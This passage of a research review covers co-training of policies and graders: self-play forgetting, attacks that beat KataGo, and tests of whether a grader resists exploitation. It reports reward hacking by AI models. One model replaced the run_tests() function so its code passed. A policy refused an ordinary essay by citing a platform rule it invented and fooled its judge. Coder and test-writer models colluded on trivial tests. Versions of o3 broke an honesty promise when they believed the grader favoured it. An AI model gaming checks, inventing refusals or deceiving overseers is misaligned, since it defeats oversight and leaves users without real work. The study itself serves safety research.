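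| Round | Two models: correct labels | Two models: benchmark average | One model: correct labels | One model: benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With GPT-4o as the reference, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. Accuracy also fell when measured against the other reference, though its level was different. Some of the decline could come from the reference models' own mistakes, since the questions were getting harder.

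Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels were the main reason the benchmark scores eventually dropped. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving when only 48.8% were. They suggest that training on self-written data also reduces a model's variety and amplifies its biases. But the small model's first decline was only 0.2 points, which is weak evidence against bad labels as the main cause.

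Training the challenger also mattered less for the larger model. Questions from an untrained challenger raised Qwen3-8B's benchmark average from 48.6 to 52.1, and a trained challenger raised it to 53.7, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the challenger adapting. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that share was about one third.

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same decay in VisPlay, a system that writes questions about images. VisPlay's label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. The paper proposes having a model turn each image into a structured description, from which a program writes questions and computes the answers. The computation is exact, but another model checks the description, so a mistake that both models make would still produce wrong labels.

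A small amount of trusted data is another anchor. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the solver's training. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which uses some labelled data, the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds. That method labels existing questions, with no challenger making them harder, and this may explain the difference as much as the trusted data does.

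### Coders and test writers

When a model writes both programs and the tests that check them, it controls its own grader. *Code-A1* (2026) warns that if such a model can see the program while writing the tests, it learns to write trivial tests that the program passes. This collusion is the closest published case to the leaky checker that both models exploit. Hiding the program prevents the collusion, but the tests become generic and miss bugs specific to that program.

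*Code-A1* instead trains two models with opposed rewards. The coder is rewarded for passing tests and the test writer for exposing defects, so the test writer can safely see the program. If the test writer were rewarded only for failures, it could write tests that expect wrong outputs, which every correct program would fail, just as every agent fails in a maze with no route. Its reward therefore also depends on whether the tests are valid. The method also stores past mistakes for replay. Its coders matched or beat models trained on human-written tests, which is evidence that the coders are good but not that the tests would withstand a new policy.

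*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. It needs no reference solutions because the model's programs supervise its tests. The researchers then used the trained model's tests as the reward for training the original base model again. The gains were competitive with those from tests that had trusted labels. The new policy started from the same base model as the test writer, so the experiment doesn't show how the tests would hold up against a stronger policy.

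## What self-play shows about forgetting and hidden weaknesses

A policy that trains against a changing opponent, such as a test writer or an adapting grader, can get better against the current version and worse against earlier ones. Under the premise of Retention, this doesn't happen, because a repair covers a whole class of exploit and later training doesn't undo it. Game-playing programs are good for testing this premise because researchers can save every old version and play the versions against each other.

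### Winning every round and getting nowhere

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version only against the previous one. The first version always plays rock. The second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, yet the fourth is identical to the first. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about its StarCraft II program, uses this example to explain why forgetting is the main drawback of self-play. A grader that trains only on the policy's latest answers can cycle in the same way, as RARO's critic did without its replay buffer.

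Training against the latest version works if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others.

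For example, suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. We score each result by how many points it is above or below 50%, and rate each program by its average score against all three programs, counting a tie with itself. The ratings are 10 points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. Based on ratings alone, A should beat C by 20 points, or win 70% of the time. The cyclic part subtracts 30 points, so A wins 40%.

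A new version can beat its predecessor through either part, but only gains in the transitive part add up over many rounds.

### The spinning top

Some games are more cyclic than others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy playing have a common shape. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among players of equal skill, the game looks like a spinning top. Mediocre players have many styles that beat one another in cycles. This cycling decreases toward the top, where results depend mostly on skill.

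"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a very large number of strategies of middling skill that beat one another in cycles. In the paper's construction, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, and then one of them loses on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, and Go has room for enough signalling to allow a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No one trying to win would play these strategies, but a learning algorithm might drift among similar ones.

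Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They sampled about 1,000 strategies for each of several games and started with a population of the weakest. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game, but above a critical size the population reached the best strategies in almost every case. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population size was enough.

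A developer can't easily find the critical size in advance, because that would require searching the whole game. It is similarly unclear how many kinds of old exploit a grader needs to remember. It may be ten or ten thousand, and a developer can't tell which from the policy's continued improvement against the grader.

### Learning from a population of opponents

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version trains against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the first version plays rock and the next two play paper. The fourth faces one rock player and two paper players, so scissors now does as well as paper. If the learner switches whenever two moves are equally good, four of the first 12 versions play rock, five play paper and three play scissors. As more versions are added, the shares approach a third each, which is the equilibrium.

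The newest version still plays a single move, and anyone who knows which move can beat it. As in the xy game, only the average of all versions approaches the equilibrium, so a developer who used fictitious play to train graders would have to keep using the old ones.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalize fictitious play into a method called policy-space response oracles. It starts with one random policy for each player and repeats these steps:

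1. Play each player's saved policies against the opponent's saved policies and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of the saved policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture. The mixture stays fixed during this step, so ordinary reinforcement learning works.
4. Add the new policies to the saved ones.

The method's behavior depends on the mixture of opponents. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent reproduces the circular learning in rock-paper-scissors, and equal weights give fictitious play. The double oracle algorithm instead uses the Nash equilibrium of the table. With exact best responses, it always reaches an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to try every strategy first.

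Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations that the mixture never produces. They therefore give every saved policy a minimum share of the games. If a grader's training drops exploits that no longer earn reward, the grader may likewise fail to catch them.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods on two highly cyclic games of dividing limited resources. Self-play did worst when they judged only its final agent. When they counted every agent self-play had produced, the gap narrowed in one game, and in the other self-play slightly beat two of the population methods. Much of self-play's weakness in these games came from discarding earlier agents.

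### The AlphaStar league

In the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, strategies form strong cycles because each type of army is weak against some other type. DeepMind reports that fictitious play alone, which trains an agent against an equal mixture of its past versions, didn't produce strong agents there. The agent played many games against opponents it already beat nearly every time, and an equal mixture gives little weight to a rare but effective counter-strategy.

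Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar's solution. A saved opponent's chance of being the next one is proportional to

(1 − w)^p

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive constant. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

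The league had three kinds of agent. Main agents, which the researchers meant to deploy, played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against opponents chosen by this formula from all saved players, and 15% against old main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters. Main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by every player in the league. The researchers regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to a policy that had learned from human games, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

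The evidence on forgetting comes from smaller experiments with one map and one matchup. Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training. The average was 46% with self-play alone and 69% to 71% with three methods that included past opponents. Self-play agents still rated highly against a set of test agents, so an ordinary measure of strength would have missed the forgetting. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

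In the full run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which is encouraging because each reset produced a new attacker. The equilibrium mixture over all saved players also gave little weight to old ones, which suggests the league wasn't cycling. But every exploiter had a limited number of training steps and started from the same human-trained policy, so a different kind of attacker might have done better. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official game server, but it played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games didn't test whether people could exploit it in repeated play.

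All of this was expensive. Twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors each, and the league accumulated almost 900 players.

### A wind farm trained three ways

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They simulated two wind turbines, one downwind of the other. A controller can turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the one behind. An adversary falsified the controller's readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, within fixed limits, to make the turbines produce less power.

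The researchers trained controllers in three ways:

- against the latest adversary only;
- against all past adversaries and random sensor noise, with equal weights;
- at the same time as the adversary, with both updating continuously.

The best controller from each method, and one trained only on random noise, were then tested against the strongest adversaries. The controller trained against the latest adversary produced 7.9% more power in its worst case than turbines that simply faced the wind. The other controllers' worst cases included a loss of 32% and, for the one trained on noise, a loss of 39%.

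Training against only the latest adversary caused forgetting. Successive controllers tended to get worse with accurate sensors, and one could no longer operate without an adversary. The controllers trained against all past adversaries did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round. The winning controller came from the seventh round of training against only the latest adversary. The researchers chose it because it performed best on average against all the adversaries from that method, so they used the stored adversaries to select a controller instead of to train one.

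Equal weights may also have held back the controller that trained against every past adversary, because the most dangerous adversary got only a small share of its episodes. AlphaStar's formula is designed to avoid this problem. Quick and colleagues stress that results vary so much between training runs that a new run would almost certainly give different numbers. They also doubt that any of the three methods would ever converge. The study therefore supports the claim that forgetting happens more strongly than it supports any one method as the best.

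### When one side gets too far ahead

Researchers in evolutionary computation were training opponents together before any of this work. Zong and colleagues trace the idea to W. Daniel Hillis, who in 1990 evolved sorting networks together with the lists used to test them. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list of numbers in order. The networks did well when they sorted the lists, and the lists did well when the networks failed to sort them. The tests got harder as the networks improved, so a network couldn't succeed by handling only a fixed set of easy cases.

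Coevolution also has a known failure called loss of engagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that neither learns anything. Balduzzi and colleagues explain the mathematics with the Elo model used to rate chess players. The chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−αd))

where d is the difference in ratings and α is a positive constant. A small improvement in rating raises the chance of winning at the rate αP(1 − P). This is 0.25α for an even match and about 0.01α for a player who wins 99% of the time, so the learning signal is 25 times weaker. The loser's signal is just as weak.

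When an exploiter was losing too often, Vinyals and colleagues chose its opponents with probability proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the exploiter's estimated chance of winning. This favours opponents of about equal strength. The equivalent mismatch in policy-grader training is a grader that rejects every answer or a policy that fools the grader every time. Training against a population makes this less likely because it usually contains some opponent at a useful level.

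### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Remembering old opponents can't protect a program from an attack that none of them used. The clearest example is KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. It was the strongest one openly available when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it planned ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an attacker that starts out playing randomly would almost never beat the full-strength version.

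The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers prevented this with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. With 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly the number of positions its search examines), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but this attacker won 97% of games against it. At 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72%. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

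The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Go therefore has a cycle that reaches the very top of the skill range, where the spinning-top picture predicts little cycling. But Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies mainly from general-purpose search programs, which are unlikely to produce a strategy designed to beat one opponent. They had warned that reinforcement learning might find very weak strategies that still beat their target.

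Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the ring attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had found the weakness before.

### Three defences that new attackers broke

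KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the repaired program, using about half the compute of the original attack, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after a further year of training, along with two others. The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the program played the latest attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A convolutional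 network might misjudge large rings because it learns a local rule for whether a group is safe.

The table gives the results of new or further-trained attackers, along with each attacker's training computation as a share of the computation used for the defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offers a two-stone trap | 512 | 6% | 91% |
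| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, second separately trained | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The last figure is high mainly because the vision transformer had little training. It plays at about the level of top human professionals, and the original ring attacker still beat it in 2.5% of games without ever having trained against it, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which resisted ring positions better but remained vulnerable.

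The nine-round race distinguishes the two parts of Retention. The program remembered what it had learned. Given at least a little search, it usually beat every earlier attacker, because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. It failed because each repair covered too few variations of the attack. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and an amateur can defend against any of the rings by capturing the stones inside first, but the program had to learn each variation separately.

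One of the separately trained attackers learned a ring attack even though it started from a checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the attack. This suggests the weakness was still large and easy to reach after nine rounds.

The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games, and more training didn't help. The defended program also became weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the program it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so the number of attacks limited the race. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation and collecting many more of them.

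Neither Go team tried a league or policy-space response oracles, though both suggest such methods. Their results are therefore evidence only against self-play with repairs and this particular arms race. Training against a large and varied population of attackers might have removed the weaknesses.

### What carries over to graders

The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so every training game had a correct label, including those KataGo lost to a ring attack. The failures therefore can't come from a missing or mistaken anchor, which leaves Search and Retention as the weak premises. Graders for open-ended work have the same difficulties and usually worse labels.

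The defended Go program corresponds to the grader, and the attacker to a new policy that trains against it after deployment. If an arms race ended with a grader that beat every exploit in its history, its developer would be in the same position as Tseng and colleagues after the ninth round. Graders could be at a greater disadvantage than the Go programs. The Go attackers mostly needed much less computation than the programs they beat, whereas the verifiers in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments were far smaller than the provers they judged.

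Graders have some advantages over the victim in the Go attacks. The Go attackers could hardly win by playing well, so they could earn reward only through exploits. A policy that can already do its task can also earn reward honestly, but the grader loses this advantage on tasks the policy can't do. The Go attackers could also use the victim's network while planning each move, whereas a policy in training usually receives only a score for its finished answer.

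A developer can also keep watching a grader during training. Tseng and colleagues' attackers faced a frozen program, and they suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it, so a developer who noticed a new exploit early could probably repair it. Each repair would still have to cover variations that the policy hadn't tried, and the ring attacks show that a repair may cover very little even when the labels are perfect.

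## How to measure whether co-training has reached a robust reward

Tseng and colleagues had to train new attackers against their Go program to learn how large its weakness still was. A developer who co-trains a policy and a grader can more easily check the two losses, the policy's reward and the grader's benchmark score, but all of these can stay steady while the grader remains exploitable.

### Why steady numbers don't show convergence

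A player's loss depends on how well it does against the other player's current version, so if both change at the same pace, both losses stay flat. Two rock-paper-scissors players who each win half of their decided games may be choosing at random, or they may be cycling through the three moves as each tries to counter the other.

The policy's reward can be just as uninformative. In the inspection game, when the grader checks 40% of answers, the policy earns 0.6 on average whether it always exploits or never does.

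A fixed benchmark can't show a grader's errors on answers that only the current policy writes. Cooper's reward model scored about 89% on such a benchmark both before co-training, when a policy could exploit it, and afterwards. A benchmark can even rank a less robust grader above a more robust one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained several judges to imitate a stronger "gold" judge and measured their agreement with it on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used a rubric but didn't reason first reached 89.7, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason reached 85.9. Policies trained against the larger judge hacked it, while those trained against the smaller one kept improving by the gold judge's measure.

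Five other tests are more informative. The later ones are stronger and mostly more expensive.

### Comparing the proxy with a trusted reward

The developer can score a sample of the policy's outputs throughout training with something more reliable than the grader, then plot both scores. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute the true reward of every output. In this task, rules allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter language model, explains a decision by citing features, and it earns full reward if it cites exactly the features that determine the decision.

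One of their flawed verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so a policy could always pass by citing nearly everything. After 150 training steps, this verifier gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.940 on rules not used in training, but their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

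The size of the gap can be misleading. Another verifier used an outdated copy of the rules and scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average. The policies trained against it still ended at 0.875 and 0.840, because the verifier ranked explanations in nearly the right order. A developer should therefore worry most when the trusted score falls, even if the gap is small.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the verifiers before any training, by measuring how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 21% for the verifier that rewarded over-citing and 2% to 4% for two versions of the outdated one. This check predicted which kinds of verifier would do harm, but not how much. In ten runs on a second software setup, the verifier that rewarded over-citing lowered the policy's true reward by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments.

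A developer with an exact reward for every answer would train on it. In practice, trusted scores usually cover only a sample of answers, and they reveal only the exploits that the current policy uses. All the verifiers in these experiments also stayed fixed. In co-training, the gap can close either because the developer has repaired the grader or because the policy has stopped using an exploit that the grader would still reward.

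### A control run without the loophole

A developer who knows of a loophole can train a second policy in an otherwise identical environment without the loophole. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post from a project in the MATS research programme, did this with programming problems. In one version, the model's program could replace run_tests(), the function that checks the answer. The prompt named the function but didn't say that the model could replace it.

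Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat this way in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps with the loophole, it cheated in about 79% of answers to the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. The policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems without the loophole cheated in about 0% of answers, so the habit came from training with the loophole.

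A control run also shows how well a policy does when it has to work honestly. A co-trained policy should cheat no more than the control and solve at least as many problems.

One run per method isn't enough. When the researchers penalised cheating with a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the runs still learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. Each run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs.

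The developer can remove only a loophole that somebody has found, so the control may contain others. Policies that trained with the loophole and a perfect monitor solved more problems than the control. The post suggests that, even without the loophole, the control might have learned something like tampering that the researchers could not easily detect.

### Judges from other model families

Where no program can compute the true reward, a developer can ask models from other families to grade the same answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with one model grading each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded answers, but its grades were not used in training.

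One study measured what share of the criteria that the training grader had newly credited all three judges on a panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion probably makes these figures too low.

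The panel also exposed a problem with the rubrics. After the policy was trained with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy's answers had become more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. A panel that uses the same rubrics as the training grader would miss this problem.

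The panel requires three verdicts from leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper measure that uses the policy's own probabilities. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. It also showed when the policies trained with GPT-4o mini had stopped improving, which the training reward never did.

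Judges from different families can share errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. A shared error caused the gold scores to keep rising in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. When asked for an essay on personal habits, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused and cited a platform rule it had made up. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by a note that the refusal was correct. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rewarded this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

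The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's other part, and policies that started from two Qwen models did less well. Both deceived judges come from OpenAI, and the training judge had learned from reasoning supplied by the gold judge. A judge from an unrelated family might have caught the trick, and a person who read a few of the answers would have caught it immediately.

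### Every saved grader against every saved policy

A table that pairs every saved grader with every saved policy can show whether the grader is forgetting earlier exploits. The developer uses the anchor to identify exploits among each policy's answers, then scores all the exploits with every grader. In the invented example below, each policy trained against the grader with the same number, and each later grader trained on the previous policy's exploits. Each entry is the share of a policy's exploits that a grader accepts.

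| | Policy 1's exploits | Policy 2's exploits | Policy 3's exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Grader 2 | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| Grader 3 | 60% | 5% | 65% |

Grader 3 accepts 60% of policy 1's exploits, while grader 2 accepted only 10% of them. The policy and grader are therefore cycling, even though grader 3 accepts only 5% of policy 2's exploits. Policy 3 already exploits the lost repair. Graders 1 and 3 accept most of its exploits and grader 2 rejects most of them, just as with policy 1's. If the grader had retained its repairs, each later grader would accept few exploits from any earlier policy.

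The developer also needs a second table for honest answers, because a grader that rejects everything would score 0% throughout this one. For 20 rounds with 500 exploits each, the developer needs 10,000 confirmed exploits and 200,000 gradings. The gradings take little compute because they require no training, but confirming the exploits may take a lot of work.

The table includes only exploits that the training run has produced. With a little search, the Go program would have done well on such a table after its nine-round arms race, but new attackers still beat it.

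### Training a new policy against the frozen grader

The most direct test follows the definition of a robust reward. The developer freezes the final grader and trains new policies against it until their reward stops rising. At least one should be stronger than the original policy, and at least one should be an exploit-seeker that earns reward only for exploits the anchor confirms. This test estimates exploitability, which is how much a player could gain against a frozen opponent by training a new best response:

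max over π′ of J(π′, φ) − J(π, φ)

Here π is the current policy, φ is the frozen grader, π′ is any other policy, and J is the average reward that the grader gives.

GAN researchers use a related measure, the duality gap. If V(G, D) is the quantity that the generator G minimizes and the discriminator D maximizes, the gap is

max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V(G′, D)

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain while the other stays frozen, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If the players of the xy game must keep x and y between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|. When they circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.5, the value of xy averages zero over each lap, but the gap stays between 0.5 and about 0.71. For a developer who wants a robust reward, the relevant part of the gap is how much a new generator could gain against the frozen discriminator.

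Measuring exploitability in reward isn't enough. When the policy leads the inspection game, the grader checks nothing and the policy earns about 0.64. A new policy that always exploits would earn 1, so exploitability is about 0.36, which reveals the problem. But at the Nash equilibrium every policy earns 0.6, so exploitability is zero even though a new policy could exploit in every answer without losing reward. Exploitability can also be positive only because a new policy does the task better. The developer therefore also has to check the new policies' answers against the anchor and measure how many are exploits.

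Each new policy needs a full training run, which can take as much compute as the original. Even then, training may not find the best response, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that a trained attacker's attacks became less varied over time, and that this happened faster against a frozen defender. An attacker that settles on one successful exploit stops exploring others. A developer can reduce this problem by running several attackers and giving no reward for exploits that earlier attackers already found.

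Planting flaws in the grader can show how much an attacker misses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a judge to study when training exploits them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, reports an experiment with eight planted biases. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. An attacker can therefore fail to find any flaw in a grader that has one.

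### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the developer checks 1,000 answers and finds no exploits. If the true exploit rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still produce 3,000 exploits in a million training rollouts (sampled attempts at a task). Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about 3 million answers without an exploit.

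Reinforcement learning can then amplify whatever remains. In *Steering RL Training*, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers before training. A test of 1,000 answers would have had a 41% chance of finding no cases. But training sampled 256 answers per step, so at that rate a case would appear about every four steps. If the odds of cheating rise by 4.3% per step, the rate goes from 0.09% to 79% in 200 steps.

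The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same effect using a method inspired by population genetics. Beam's developers found that a behaviour's frequency can change dramatically during reinforcement learning, and that they could predict the changes more accurately by combining its starting frequency with its advantage under the reward function. A rare exploit with a large advantage is therefore a bigger risk than a more common one that earns little extra, but counting exploits in a policy's current answers doesn't show how large each one's advantage is.

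### The attacker's cost of the first exploit

Developers could make these tests comparable by reporting, after each round of co-training, how much computation a new attacker needs to find its first confirmed exploit of the frozen grader. The attacker's model, starting point and training method should stay the same from round to round. Developers should run several attackers each time, since the planted biases show how widely the computation needed can vary. If none finds an exploit, the developer should report the computation used as a minimum.

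Suppose an attacker needs 20 GPU-hours to find the first exploit after round one, 60 after round two and 200 after round three. This increase suggests that the repairs cover whole classes of exploit, so the attacker has to search further each time. The developer should also check that the grader still accepts honest work, because a grader that rejects almost everything would produce the same increase.

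A flat curve, such as 20, 25 and 20 GPU-hours, suggests that each repair blocks the latest exploit but leaves many others equally easy to find. If the compute needed to find an exploit falls from 20 to 8 to 3 GPU-hours, the grader is getting worse. It may be losing earlier repairs, or the repairs may be creating new flaws. The grader-by-policy table can help tell these apart, because exploits that were repaired earlier will already be in it.

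Even if a fixed attacker needs more and more compute to find its first exploit, the reward may not be robust against a much larger training run. If the first exploit takes 200 GPU-hours to find and the next policy will train for 10,000, that policy may well find it. The developer should therefore compare the compute needed to find an exploit with the training planned for the next policy, and test a stronger attacker alongside the fixed one.

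### Which tests the published experiments ran

The co-training experiments on language models mostly ran one or two of these tests, often in a reduced form.

| Test | Experiments that ran it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reward during training | Kenton and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues had true answers, but Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model |
| Control without the loophole | Kenton and colleagues | A single run that trained on true answers |
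| Judges from other families | Gauthier and colleagues; Bukharin and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues used one judge, and some exploits probably fooled Bukharin and colleagues' judge |
| Saved graders against saved policies | Kenton and colleagues | Only versions from 5% of the training run apart |
| New policy against the frozen grader | OpenAI's prover-verifier team; Bukharin and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues; Beigi and colleagues | Only the OpenAI team and Bukharin and colleagues trained new exploit-seekers |

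OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments came closest to reporting how much training it takes to find the first exploit, since they showed that sneaky provers needed more training to succeed in later rounds.

### Whether the policy pursues the task or the grader's approval

All of these tests measure the grader or the policy's answers. If the grader rewards good work, a policy that aims to do the task and one that aims to satisfy the grader will give the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A robust reward wouldn't prevent reward-seeking. The two policies could behave differently after deployment, when there is no grader or a different one that makes mistakes.

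Researchers can measure reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then comparing how the copies behave on the same task. They keep the claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and do what it predicts the evaluator wants.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty. When the documents swapped the two preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the late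 version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did. This dependence also grew during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. These rates don't describe a released model, because the versions had no safety training.

Training on reward hacking can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. In the same study, versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted their behaviour towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

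Training on more varied tasks is a common remedy for exploits, but it may favour reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework could help researchers test whether variety has this effect.

The blog post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simplified model, the policy can either use a skill specific to each environment or reason about what the grader will reward. If 100,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, each specific skill gets 10,000. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 100. If reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between environments, it can benefit from all 100,000 updates in both cases. So even if this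 reasoning is rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant.

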